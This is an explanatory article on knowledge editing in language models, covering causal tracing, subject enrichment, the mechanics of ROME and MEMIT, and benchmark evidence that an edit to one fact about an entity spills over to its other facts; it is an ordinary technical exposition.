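# How editing one fact about an entity affects the model's other facts about it

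## What does a language model hold about an entity, and where?

Knowledge editing means changing a fact that a language model has learned without retraining the whole model. An editor may do this because the fact is out of date or was wrong when the model learned it. The usual target is one fact about one entity, such as a person, a company or a city, but the model holds many other facts about that entity. Changing one fact often disturbs unrelated ones, while facts that should change with it stay the same. This happens partly because of how the model holds facts about an entity.

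### Triples, tokens and layers

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$, such as (Lionel Messi, native language, Spanish). To test whether a model holds this fact, they prompt it with the subject and relation, as in "Lionel Messi's native language is", and check whether it continues with "Spanish". The same model will probably also get Messi's sport and country right, and all these objects are his attributes. A fact edit is a change to the model meant to replace the object of one triple, for instance so that the model answers "German" here.

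A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a name often takes up several. For every token the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates it in a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of one layer as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ is the output of the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part). Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector is a running sum, and the usual name for that sum is the residual stream.

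Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one token position to another. The MLP layer processes each position separately, using two matrices. The first turns the incoming vector into a set of activations, called the key. The second, the output matrix, multiplies the key to produce another vector, called the value, which is added to the running sum. These names come from a view of the MLP layer as a memory, in which a key that represents Messi retrieves a value that encodes something about him.

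Attention in these models also lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In "Lionel Messi's native language is", the model therefore computes the vector at "Messi", called the subject representation, without access to the words "native language". This vector is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about his language or his sport. In "The native language of Lionel Messi is", the relation comes first and could in principle affect the subject representation.

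### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find which of these vectors a factual answer depends on. The method runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model completes the Messi prompt with "Spanish", and the researcher saves every internal vector. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the name, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The model loses much of the information about whom the prompt concerns and will probably get the answer wrong. The restored run starts with the same noise, but the researcher puts back the saved clean vector at one chosen token and layer, then lets the computation continue. If the model predicts "Spanish" again, that vector carried the information needed for the answer.

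Two differences in probability express the result. The total effect is how much the noise costs, $P[o] - P_*[o]$, where the star marks the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a vector $h$ is how much of that loss it wins back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Meng and colleagues averaged these over 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, is now a small and old model. It gave the right object a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and the paper puts the total effect at 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. (The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for what looks like the same spot, which would make the effect about 6.5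 points, so the exact size is somewhat uncertain.) This early site was the new finding. A second group of influential vectors sits at the last token of the prompt in the late layers, as expected, since the model's prediction is read off there.

They then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately to see which matter at the early site. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the effect of restoring MLP outputs then peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. In a further test, they restored a clean vector but froze the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Clean vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to turn a recognisable name into information that determines the answer.

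From this they conjectured that middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject, called its key, and return memorised properties of the subject. In their account, these properties add up over several layers, and attention then copies the sum to the last token. ROME, the editing method in the same paper, applies this conjecture by rewriting what one MLP layer returns for the subject's key. Any edit that does this is a subject-token edit.

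Some names don't fit the averages. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token is "Windows", and the model's answer about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters does not depend on "Electric". The method is also limited, because adding noise to the name can reveal only the route that the name's information takes. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) adds noise to the relation's words instead and finds the largest effects at the last relation token.

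It is not entirely clear whether the MLP result carries over to newer models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models with 100 facts. In GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers stood out, as in earlier work. In Qwen models, early attention layers stood out too, but the tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention outputs helped a lot, and blocking attention outputs outright did serious damage. But severing the attention layers with the most concentrated effect lowered that effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layers.

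Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention. But early attention layers also have to combine the pieces of a name at its last token. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) places this step at the start of recall. Blocking early attention could therefore leave the MLP layers without a usable key, even if the facts are stored in the MLP layers.

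### Does the model load everything, or look up what the prompt asks for?

Tracing shows that the vector at the end of the name matters. By the time the model processes the relation, that vector may contain only Messi's language or his sport and country as well, and tracing can't distinguish between the two.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, argue that a model's early and middle layers load many attributes into its representation of the subject, whichever attribute the prompt is about. They call this subject enrichment, and tested it on GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They projected the subject representation onto the model's vocabulary, as if the model were about to predict a word from it, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list includes "football",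 "NFL", "retired" and "Award". They then measured what share of the 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This "attributes rate" came close to 50% at the last subject token in the upper layers, well above the other positions they checked.

The name alone does not account for the rate. The average of the name's input embeddings gave a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. When Geva and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 XL, the rate fell by about 88%. Setting the attention outputs to zero in the same way lowered it by less than 30%.

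To trace how the right attribute gets from the name to the end of the prompt, they also blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking the relation's words in earlier layers lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, while blocking the subject's tokens in later layers lowered it by up to 60%. So the last token receives the relation first and can then act as a query on the enriched subject. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention update to the last token had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates.

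The attributes rate is a loose measure because it counts words that appear near the subject in an encyclopedia, and these need not be attributes. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The correct attribute also ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject representation's ranking of words just before an attention head extracted it. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head already mapped a token of the name to the attribute. Some of the factual association therefore seems to be stored in heads that act after the relation has arrived.

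This does not rule out a rival account, query-dependent retrieval, in which the model looks up a fact only after processing the relation. *Back Attention* (2025) describes recall in four stages. Two are enrichment and extraction at the entity, as in Geva and colleagues' account, and the other two are the same steps at the relation. On this description, much of the lookup can happen at the relation, where the model has both the entity's name and what is being asked about it.

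In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found evidence for both accounts in one model, Pythia-2.8B. Some attention heads read attributes off the subject whichever relation the prompt contains. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still pushes the model towards "basketball", which is hard to explain unless the subject representation already contained the sport. Other heads attend to the relation and raise the probability of countries in general, with little regard to the subject. A third group attends to both. These heads often favour the right country even when reading from the relation's tokens, because information about the subject has spread there. Late MLP layers also raise the probability of countries in general. The model produces the right answer because these contributions add up to favour it, though many of them could not produce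 it alone.

Experiments on more recent models leave the question open. Hochman and colleagues took the entity's vectors after a given layer and fed them unchanged to every later layer. On average, Llama 3.1 8B needed only about the first 5 of its 32 layers at the entity's tokens to answer correctly, and Qwen3 8B needed about 8 of 36. This fits early enrichment well, but a vector that only identified Angela Merkel might also be enough, since later layers still run at the other positions and could retrieve the fact there. For more than 80% of facts, they also found a second, deeper set of layers that could do the same job, and they call the view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers simplistic.

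Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, swapped vectors between pairs of prompts in four models from the Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 families. At the last token, the relation began to determine the answer 10 to 16 layers before the entity did, as both accounts predict. Swapping the vector at the entity's own token changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time in early and middle layers. In the first layers this amounts to swapping the name, so the result shows that the entity's identity is available early but gives little evidence about its attributes.

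Enrichment is still the majority view. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) describes the mechanistic literature as converging on the idea that much factual knowledge attaches to the subject before the model processes the relation. "Much" rather than "all" seems right, because evidence from Pythia and from the attention heads in GPT-2 XL suggests that a substantial part of factual recall happens only after the model processes the relation.

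### Two strengths of the shared bundle

The shared bundle hypothesis is that a model stores and retrieves an entity's attributes together, so that changing one disturbs the others. Even if enrichment gathers many attributes in one vector, that does not establish the hypothesis. It shows when and where the attributes appear, but not whether one can change without disturbing the others.

In its strong form, the hypothesis is that nobody can change the attributes separately. Any change to the weights that turns Messi's language into German will also shift his sport or his country, however careful the editor is. In its weak form, the attributes share an address but have separable contents. The address is the key that the model computes at the end of the name. The contents are what comes back for that key, and they might be a plain sum with one term for each relation:

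$$x_s \approx \sum_r v_r(o_{s,r})$$

Here $x_s$ is the vector for subject $s$, $o_{s,r}$ is its attribute under relation $r$, and $v_r$ gives the vector for that attribute. Replacing the term for Spanish with the term for German leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

A transformer can at least learn to represent a subject as a sum of terms, one for each attribute. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies small models trained to memorise several attributes for each of many subjects. The learned subject embeddings were approximately such sums, and the MLP layer selected the term for the queried relation. The same layer worked on entirely new sets of facts without retraining, so it had learned to select terms rather than memorise facts. The required embedding width grows with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. These are controlled toy models,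 and a language model trained on ordinary text may be much messier. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* suggests that the sum is compatible with MLP lookups, which could build up the subject representation that the sum describes.

The strong form is easier to refute, because a single method that reliably changes one attribute and leaves the others alone would disprove it. The weak form is consistent with a lot of damage, because an imprecise edit can overwrite the whole value when replacing one term would have been enough.

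### Two ways an edit goes wrong

Suppose an editor changes Messi's native language to German, and the model's answer for his sport also changes. This is spill-over, an unwanted change to an unrelated attribute of the edited entity. The specificity score in CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, checks whether the same relation keeps its original answers for nearby subjects (subject specificity). The score misses spill-over because it doesn't check the edited subject's other relations (relation specificity).

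The opposite failure is leaving an entailed fact unchanged, meaning a fact that must change if the edited fact is true. For example, if a model is edited so that Messi's native language is German, it should also place his native language in the Germanic branch. If it still answers "Romance", the entailed fact has not been updated. In the literature, "ripple effect" refers to both wanted and unwanted changes.

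If an entity's attributes form a strong bundle and cannot be changed separately, we would expect spill-over, because editing one attribute would change the others too. Missed entailed facts look like the opposite failure, since facts that logically belong together do not change together, and a bundle does not obviously explain that.

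## Why does an edit made for one relation reach the others?

ROME changes a single matrix by a known formula, so we can derive how an edit affects any other prompt. The matrix, $W$, is the output matrix of one MLP layer. The columns of $K$ are the keys the layer receives in ordinary text, and the columns of $V$ are the values it should return for them. Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ is the matrix that brings $WK$ closest to $V$. An edit adds one more key-value pair, $(k_*, v_*)$.

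### The three steps of a ROME edit

The first step is to choose the key, which comes from the subject alone. ROME runs the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and reads the key at the last token of the name, in layer 18 for GPT-2 XL. The texts differ only in the random words before the name, and ROME takes the average:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the name, $x_j$ is a random prefix and $k(\cdot)$ is the vector that enters the output matrix. The prefixes make the edit work in more contexts. Without them, the overall editing score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1. This step doesn't use the relation, so an edit to Messi's club would use the same key as an edit to his language.

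The second step is to find the value, and this is where the relation comes in. ROME runs the prompt "Lionel Messi's native language is", replaces the layer's output at the end of the name with a trial vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent until the model predicts "German". It looks for the $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

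where $P_z$ gives the model's predictions with $z$ in place, $P$ gives its original predictions, $p$ is the prompt and $o^*$ is the new object. The first term is small when the model gives "German" a high probability. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, concerns another prompt, $p'$, and is explained below. The best $z$ becomes $v_*$. So far no weights have changed.

In the third step, ROME inserts the pair. It needs a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise keeps $\hat{W}K$ as close to $V$ as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

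$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The vector $\Lambda$ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently returns, divided by a scalar. The matrix $C = KK^\top$ records which directions ordinary keys tend to point in, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys in Wikipedia text. Its inverse gives more weight to directions that ordinary keys rarely use, so the edit disturbs ordinary keys less. The method is called Rank-One Model Editing because the edit is a column vector times a row vector, which is a matrix of rank one.

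### One fixed change, scaled by the key

To see what the edit does elsewhere, multiply the new matrix by any key $k$ and subtract the old output:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The first part is a vector that is the same for every prompt. The fraction is a single number that determines how much of this vector the prompt receives. It equals 1 when $k$ is $k_*$, and it should stay near 1 for other appearances of the edited subject and near 0 for a subject with a dissimilar key. Keys mostly behave this way. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that the average cosine similarity between keys was about 0.9 for phrasings of the same fact and 0.04 for different subjects.

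However, the numerator of the fraction, which Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) call "whitened similarity" in *Keys to Robust Edits*, can be low even for the right subject. ROME edits to Llama-2-7B succeeded on all the original prompts, but on only about 60% of those that reworded the subject, for example as "Republic of Slovenia" instead of "Slovenia". Different subjects can also have high similarity. Text that mentions Kobe Bryant produces a key close to Michael Jordan's, so an edit to Jordan may reach Bryant too.

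The relation can affect the fraction only through $k$. When the name comes first, the relation has no effect on $k$, because tokens can't attend to later ones. A question about Messi's language and one about his club then share a key. That key may differ a little from the averaged $k_*$, so the fraction might be 0.9 rather than 1, but it is the same for both prompts. Because a matrix can return only one value for each key, the edited layer can't return a new value for the language question and the old one for the club question. Any protection for the club fact has to come from the choice of $v_*$.

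*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) used MEMIT, a successor to ROME, to make pairs of edits to GPT-J. When both edits in a pair concerned the same subject, their keys were almost identical, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed.

### When the relation comes first

The key in "The native language of Lionel Messi is" may differ from the key in "The club of Lionel Messi is". The fraction could then be higher for language than for club, which would make the edit somewhat selective.

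ROME averages the key over random prefixes so that the words before the name matter less. An edit that depended heavily on those words would also miss paraphrases of the edited fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It found that keys from reworded prompts grow less alike in higher layers, and that ROME edits in those layers carry over to rewordings less well. An edit therefore needs a stable key to survive rewording, and a stable key also passes the change on to the other relations. Word order doesn't stop the change from reaching the answer either, since Geva and colleagues found that subject information reaches the end of the prompt in the same range of layers regardless of the order.

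A name's key changes most when no words come before it. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a name that is the first token of the prompt has a very different key from the same name later on. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) both found that ROME's original code used the averaged key in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. For some one-word subjects, this mismatch made the denominator in ROME's update about 0.04 instead of the usual 9.60 in GPT-2 XL, and a single edit could ruin the whole model.

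Yang and colleagues fixed this by using the averaged key throughout. The models no longer broke down, but in GPT-2 XL the edits now worked in only 5% of these cases. When they put random text in front of the test prompts, the edits worked in 100%. Both tests used the same edited weights, and only the key differed.

In a model with bidirectional attention, every token of the subject's name can attend to the relation's words wherever they appear, so the key can reflect both subject and relation. In principle, an edit to Messi's language could then have less effect on questions about his club. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies one such model, LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

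### A worked example with invented numbers

Even when every question about Messi receives the same change, some answers may stay the same, depending on how the later layers process the new value. Suppose, for illustration, that keys and values have two dimensions and that $C$ is the identity matrix, so that the fraction becomes $k_*^\top k / k_*^\top k_*$. Liu and colleagues also use the identity in their editing method, on the grounds that the keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular.

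The later layers find Messi's language by taking the dot product of the value with a readout direction, $u_{\text{lang}} = (1, 0)$. A negative score gives Spanish and a positive one German. For his club they use $u_{\text{club}} = (0, 1)$, where a positive score gives Inter Miami and a negative one Barcelona. Messi's key is $(1, 0)$ and his current value is $(-2, 1)$. Two possible edits raise the language score to 2:

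| | Added vector | New value | Language score | Club score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | none | (−2, 1) | −2 (Spanish) | 1 (Inter Miami) |
| Edit A | (4, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 (German) | 1 (Inter Miami) |
| Edit B | (4, −1.5) | (2, −0.5) | 2 (German) | −0.5 (Barcelona) |

Only edit B causes spill-over, but the first term of ROME's objective gives both edits the same score because it depends only on the language prompt.

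Messi's teammate Luis Suárez has the key $(0.1, 1)$ and the same starting value, $(-2, 1)$. The fraction is 0.1, so even edit B only moves his value to $(-1.6, 0.85)$, and the model still answers Spanish and Inter Miami for him. Edit B would pass a test of subject specificity but fail a test of relation specificity like the one in *Relation Also Knows*.

In general, the score along a readout direction $u$ changes by

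$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\; u^\top (v_* - Wk_*)$$

Damage therefore requires both a similar key and an added vector that overlaps the direction of the other attribute.

The readout directions may also overlap each other. Suppose the club direction is $(-0.6, 0.8)$ instead, which gives Messi a club score of 2 before the edit. Edit A now lowers that score by 2.4, to −0.4, which changes his club to Barcelona. An editor could avoid this by adding $(4, 3)$, which raises the language score by 4 and leaves the club score unchanged. But this vector has length 5 rather than 4, and ROME's optimiser uses weight decay, which favours short vectors, so the optimiser would probably not arrive at it by default. Every language edit would have to change the club score only if the two directions lay along the same line, which would be the strong form of the shared bundle in this example.

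Real models have far more dimensions, and their later layers don't read values by simple dot products. Still, measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggest the picture is roughly right. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients that pull a subject's value towards new objects for two different relations. These were nearly perpendicular, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.08, so the directions probably overlap little. They also added random noise to a value optimised for one relation, and the edit survived noise up to a length of about 93. When one value had to serve several edited relations, the limit fell to about 23. A wide range of values therefore seems to satisfy an objective that covers a single relation, and many of these would probably give wrong answers for other relations.

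### Why the "essence drift" term protects so little

The second term in ROME's objective does offer some protection. It penalises changes in the model's next-word predictions for the prompt $p'$, which has the form "{subject} is a" (here, "Lionel Messi is a"). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far these predictions move from the original ones.

Meng and colleagues added the term to prevent what they call essence drift, in which the edited subject turns into a different kind of thing. They saw this with a rival method, constrained fine-tuning. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote about the island as if it were a university campus.

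Likely next words after "Messi is a" include "footballer" and "forward", so the term should help preserve his occupation. His club, birthplace and spouse rarely come straight after that phrase, so the optimiser can change them with almost no penalty as long as the prediction for the next word stays about the same. In the worked example, a term of this kind would favour edit A over edit B only if the club also affected the words predicted after "Messi is a".

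An edit can change even what kind of thing the subject is, because the term that discourages this is only a penalty, and the optimiser can accept some of it to make the new object more likely. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, one text from GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. In the example that Meng and colleagues give for GPT-J, a larger model, the text still wrote about it as a game.

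### MEMIT spreads the change over several layers

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME to make thousands of edits at once. Its method, MEMIT, divides each edit among several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds a target vector $z$ for the running sum at the end of the name in the last of these layers, $L$. The search is much like ROME's search for $v_*$, but the published objective has no essence-drift term. On GPT-J, MEMIT also limits the change to three quarters of the original vector's length.

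MEMIT then works upwards through the layers. At layer $l$ it aims to add

$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

to the MLP output, where $h^L$ is the running sum at layer $L$, recomputed after each layer's update. Layer 3 takes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 takes a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 takes whatever is left. If every update lands as planned, the shares are equal.

Within each layer, MEMIT balances the new pairs against the old ones instead of forcing an exact match. For a single edit, its update changes the output for a key $k$ by

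$$r^l\;\frac{k_*^\top C_0^{-1} k}{1 + k_*^\top C_0^{-1} k_*}$$

where $k_*$ is now the subject's key at that layer and $C_0$ is a scaled version of $C$. The extra 1 in the denominator means that even the edited subject receives slightly less than the full change. This may be why ROME's edits carry over better to paraphrases when there are only a few of them, at the cost of slightly lower subject specificity.

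The relation doesn't appear in this fraction either. At every edited layer, the key at the end of the name depends only on the name and the words before it. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes all the layers as sharing one target difference. Each layer makes a smaller change than ROME's single layer would, but together they move the vector at "Messi" towards the same $z$, whether the question that follows is about his language or his club.

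## How much do an entity's unrelated attributes change after an edit?

A ROME edit to Messi's native language adds the same vector whether the model is then asked about his language or his club. Only experiments can show how often this changes the model's answer about his club. The first experiments on ROME could not show this because their specificity tests did not cover the edited subject's other attributes.

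### What CounterFact leaves out

CounterFact has 21,919 records, each built around one false fact for the editing method to insert. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) prints a sample record that changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. Two paraphrase prompts test whether the change survives rewording. Ten neighbourhood prompts test for damage, but they all concern the native language of other French speakers, such as Montesquieu and François Bayrou, rather than other facts about Darrieux, such as her birthplace or profession.

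A neighbourhood prompt passes if the model still assigns a higher probability to the original object ("French") than to the new one ("English"). Meng and colleagues measured a pass rate of 75.4% on GPT-2 XL after ROME edits, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model, so ROME appeared to do almost no harm on this test. The same test did detect harm from ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact. The pass rate fell to 40.4% on GPT-2 XL and 10.3% on GPT-J because the model began to give the new object for other subjects too.

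CounterFact also includes a test on longer text, but spill-over can raise its score. The model writes a passage that starts with the subject's name, and the "consistency" score measures how closely the passage's vocabulary matches texts about subjects that really have the new property. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Pierre Curie often collaborated with his wife, Marie Curie, on radiation research. After a ROME edit that made medicine his field, it wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. Meng and colleagues present this as successful generalisation, and a change of field does make a physician a more likely colleague. But it doesn't imply that Curie stopped working with his wife, and more medical vocabulary can raise the score whether or not the other changes in the passage follow from the edit.

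An older dataset, zsRE, pairs each edit with one unrelated fact drawn from a wide range. Meng and colleagues concluded that the score on these facts is not sensitive to damage, although such varied facts could in principle reveal damage anywhere in the model. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 both before editing and after ROME, and between 23.2 and 24.9 after every other editor. One likely reason is that models lack many of these facts even before editing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) found that a Llama 3 model's answers matched only about 33% of zsRE's unrelated facts. On the facts it got wrong, the model still scored 37.6% under a common scoring rule that supplies the earlier tokens of the correct answer and checks the model's prediction of each next token.

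### Testing the edited subject's other relations

*Relation Also Knows* added the missing test to CounterFact. The researchers sorted the edited subjects into people, locations, organisations and products. For each category they wrote several prompts by hand, using relations that never occur in CounterFact. Whatever the unedited model ranks first for such a prompt counts as the original answer, $o_2$. After an edit gives subject $s_1$ the new object $o_1^*$, a prompt about another relation $r_2$ passes if

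$$P[o_2 \mid s_1, r_2] > P[o_1^* \mid s_1, r_2]$$

The relation-specificity score is the percentage of prompts that pass. An unedited model always scores 100, because nothing can outrank its own top answer. The term "relation specificity" is not standard. *UniEdit* (2025), another editing benchmark, uses "Subject Specificity" for other relations of the edited subject and "Relation Specificity" for the same relation of other subjects.

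In one of the paper's examples, a ROME edit makes Messi a native speaker of Chinese, and GPT-2 XL's output for his club changes from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua. Learning that Messi speaks Chinese would give someone no reason to doubt that he played for Barcelona, though a Chinese club might be a good guess if they knew nothing else about him. In another example, an edit that makes the German footballer Marco Reus a British citizen also changes the model's answers about his wife and other relations to British ones.

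The table gives the scores from 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the model assigns a higher probability to the new object than to the old one, and the paraphrase score is the same percentage measured on reworded prompts. Subject specificity is the neighbourhood score described above.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Subject specificity | Relation specificity |
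|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 21.0 | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.2 | 47.8 | 70.6 | 74.9 |
| | MEND | 62.3 | 53.1 | 51.7 | 85.6 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| | PMET | 99.2 | 94.3 | 76.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-J | None | 13.7 | 15.3 | 83.7 | 100.0 |
| | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.4 | 80.1 | 89.1 |
| | MEND | 96.8 | 51.2 | 53.8 | 99.2 |
| | ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
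| | PMET | 99.9 | 98.7 | 79.6 | 55.6 |

Constrained fine-tuning trains the model on the new fact but limits how much each weight can change. MEND uses a second network trained to predict the weight changes for an edit. PMET, a method related to ROME, optimises the attention and MLP outputs together, then writes only the MLP part into the weights. The researchers restricted PMET to a single layer for this comparison.

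ROME is nearly perfect on the first two measures and loses little on the third, but on GPT-2 XL the new object ranked above the original answer in 58.9% of the prompts about other relations. The new object is often the wrong kind of answer, as "Chinese" would be for a question about a club. Only the essence-drift term in ROME's objective discourages this.

MEMIT scored 61.3 in a separate run of 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL. This is better than ROME's score, but MEMIT's edits were also weaker, with an efficacy of 94.9 and a paraphrase score of 79.5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making smaller changes rather than more accurate ones.

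### Can an editor succeed and still spare the other relations?

The older methods score much better than ROME on relation specificity, but a high score is weak evidence of a good editor unless its edits also work, since an editor that did nothing would score 100. The clearest case comes from 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B. Constrained fine-tuning scored 99.7 on relation specificity, but its efficacy was only 24.2. The unedited model already preferred the new object in 13.8% of cases, so fine-tuning barely changed the target facts. ROME scored 53.6 on relation specificity, with an efficacy of 99.9.

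MEND on GPT-J is better evidence against the strong form of the shared bundle, since its edits succeeded 96.8% of the time with a relation specificity of 99.2. It is not clean evidence, because MEND seems to have tied the new answer to the relation or to the exact wording more than to the subject. Subject specificity was 53.8, down from 83.7 in the unedited model. In the Messi example, the model would still name the same club for him but might say that his teammates speak Chinese too. The new object also won on only 51.2% of paraphrases.

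Constrained fine-tuning on GPT-J does well on three of the four measures, with subject specificity of 80.1 and relation specificity of 89.1. It fails on paraphrases, scoring 47.4. The method deserves little credit for its high relation specificity, because an edit that changes the answer to only one phrasing of a question about Messi's language is unlikely to change the answer to a question about his club.

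None of the editors in the table does well on all four measures. ROME and PMET change the fact under almost any wording but damage the subject's other relations, while the two older methods cause less of that damage but often lose the edit when the wording changes. The shared key would explain the results for ROME and PMET, because it carries an edit to other relations as well as to paraphrases. The consistency scores in *Relation Also Knows* fit this explanation. On GPT-2 XL, ROME had the highest consistency of the four editors (42.0, compared with 34.7 for the unedited model) and the lowest relation specificity. CounterFact's consistency score may well have partly measured spill-over.

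### Answers that change without failing the test

A prompt fails when the new object is more probable than the original answer, so the original answer can't be the model's first choice any more. But the model may prefer some other answer even when the prompt passes, because the score compares only those two candidates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edited model gives Shanghai Shenhua a probability of 0.30 for Messi's club, FC Barcelona 0.10 and "Chinese" 0.05. The model's top answer has changed to Shanghai Shenhua, but the prompt still passes because FC Barcelona is more probable than "Chinese". The paper's Messi example could also pass under this rule. ROME's score of 41.1 on GPT-2 XL is therefore an upper limit on the share of original answers that remained the model's top answer.

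The test can also exaggerate the loss of knowledge because it treats the unedited model's top prediction as the original answer, even if that prediction was wrong or had a low probability. For an obscure person, the top prediction for a spouse or an employer may be a guess only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so a small disturbance can change it even though the model had no stored fact to lose.

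Avoiding this second problem requires a model whose knowledge the experimenter fully controls. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small models like this in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*. They built two artificial graphs of facts, each with 200 entities and 50 relations. In one, every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked. In the other, a few entities had many links and most had few, which is closer to real encyclopedic data. Each fact was a three-token sequence of subject, relation and object. Models with the GPT-2 architecture and 6, 12 or 24 layers learned these facts to about 99% accuracy.

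Since the links are random, a new object for one relation doesn't imply a new object for another, so every change to the other relations counts as spill-over. After each ROME edit, Takahashi and colleagues tested the subject's other facts using the same comparison as *Relation Also Knows*, and also checked whether the model still gave the original answer.

| Graph | Layers | Original beats new object (%) | Original answer kept (%) |
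|---|---|---|---|
| Even links | 6 | 77 | 57 |
| | 12 | 90 | 40 |
| | 24 | 84 | 36 |
| Uneven links | 6 | 83 | 48 |
| | 12 | 82 | 25 |
| | 24 | 49 | 17 |

The difference between the two columns is the share of answers that changed to something other than the new object. This share was 50% in the 12-layer model with even links, where 90% of the facts passed the comparison but only 40% kept their answer. If anything similar holds for GPT-2 XL, its true rate of preserved answers is well below 41%. The models kept at least 99% of their answers about other subjects under the edited relation.

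These numbers may not carry over directly to ordinary language models. In the toy models, each name is a single token at the start of the sequence, so its key is identical for every relation, and Takahashi and colleagues edited the first MLP layer, which they had identified by causal tracing. Real names often span several tokens, and a model refines its representation of them over many layers. The toy models also kept fewer answers as they got deeper, but it is uncertain whether real models follow this trend. Of the three real models, GPT-2 XL was the deepest, with 48 layers, and ROME's relation specificity was lowest on it. But specificity was higher on Llama-2, with 32 layers, than on GPT-J, with 28, and these models differ in much more than depth.

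### Which of the subject's facts break?

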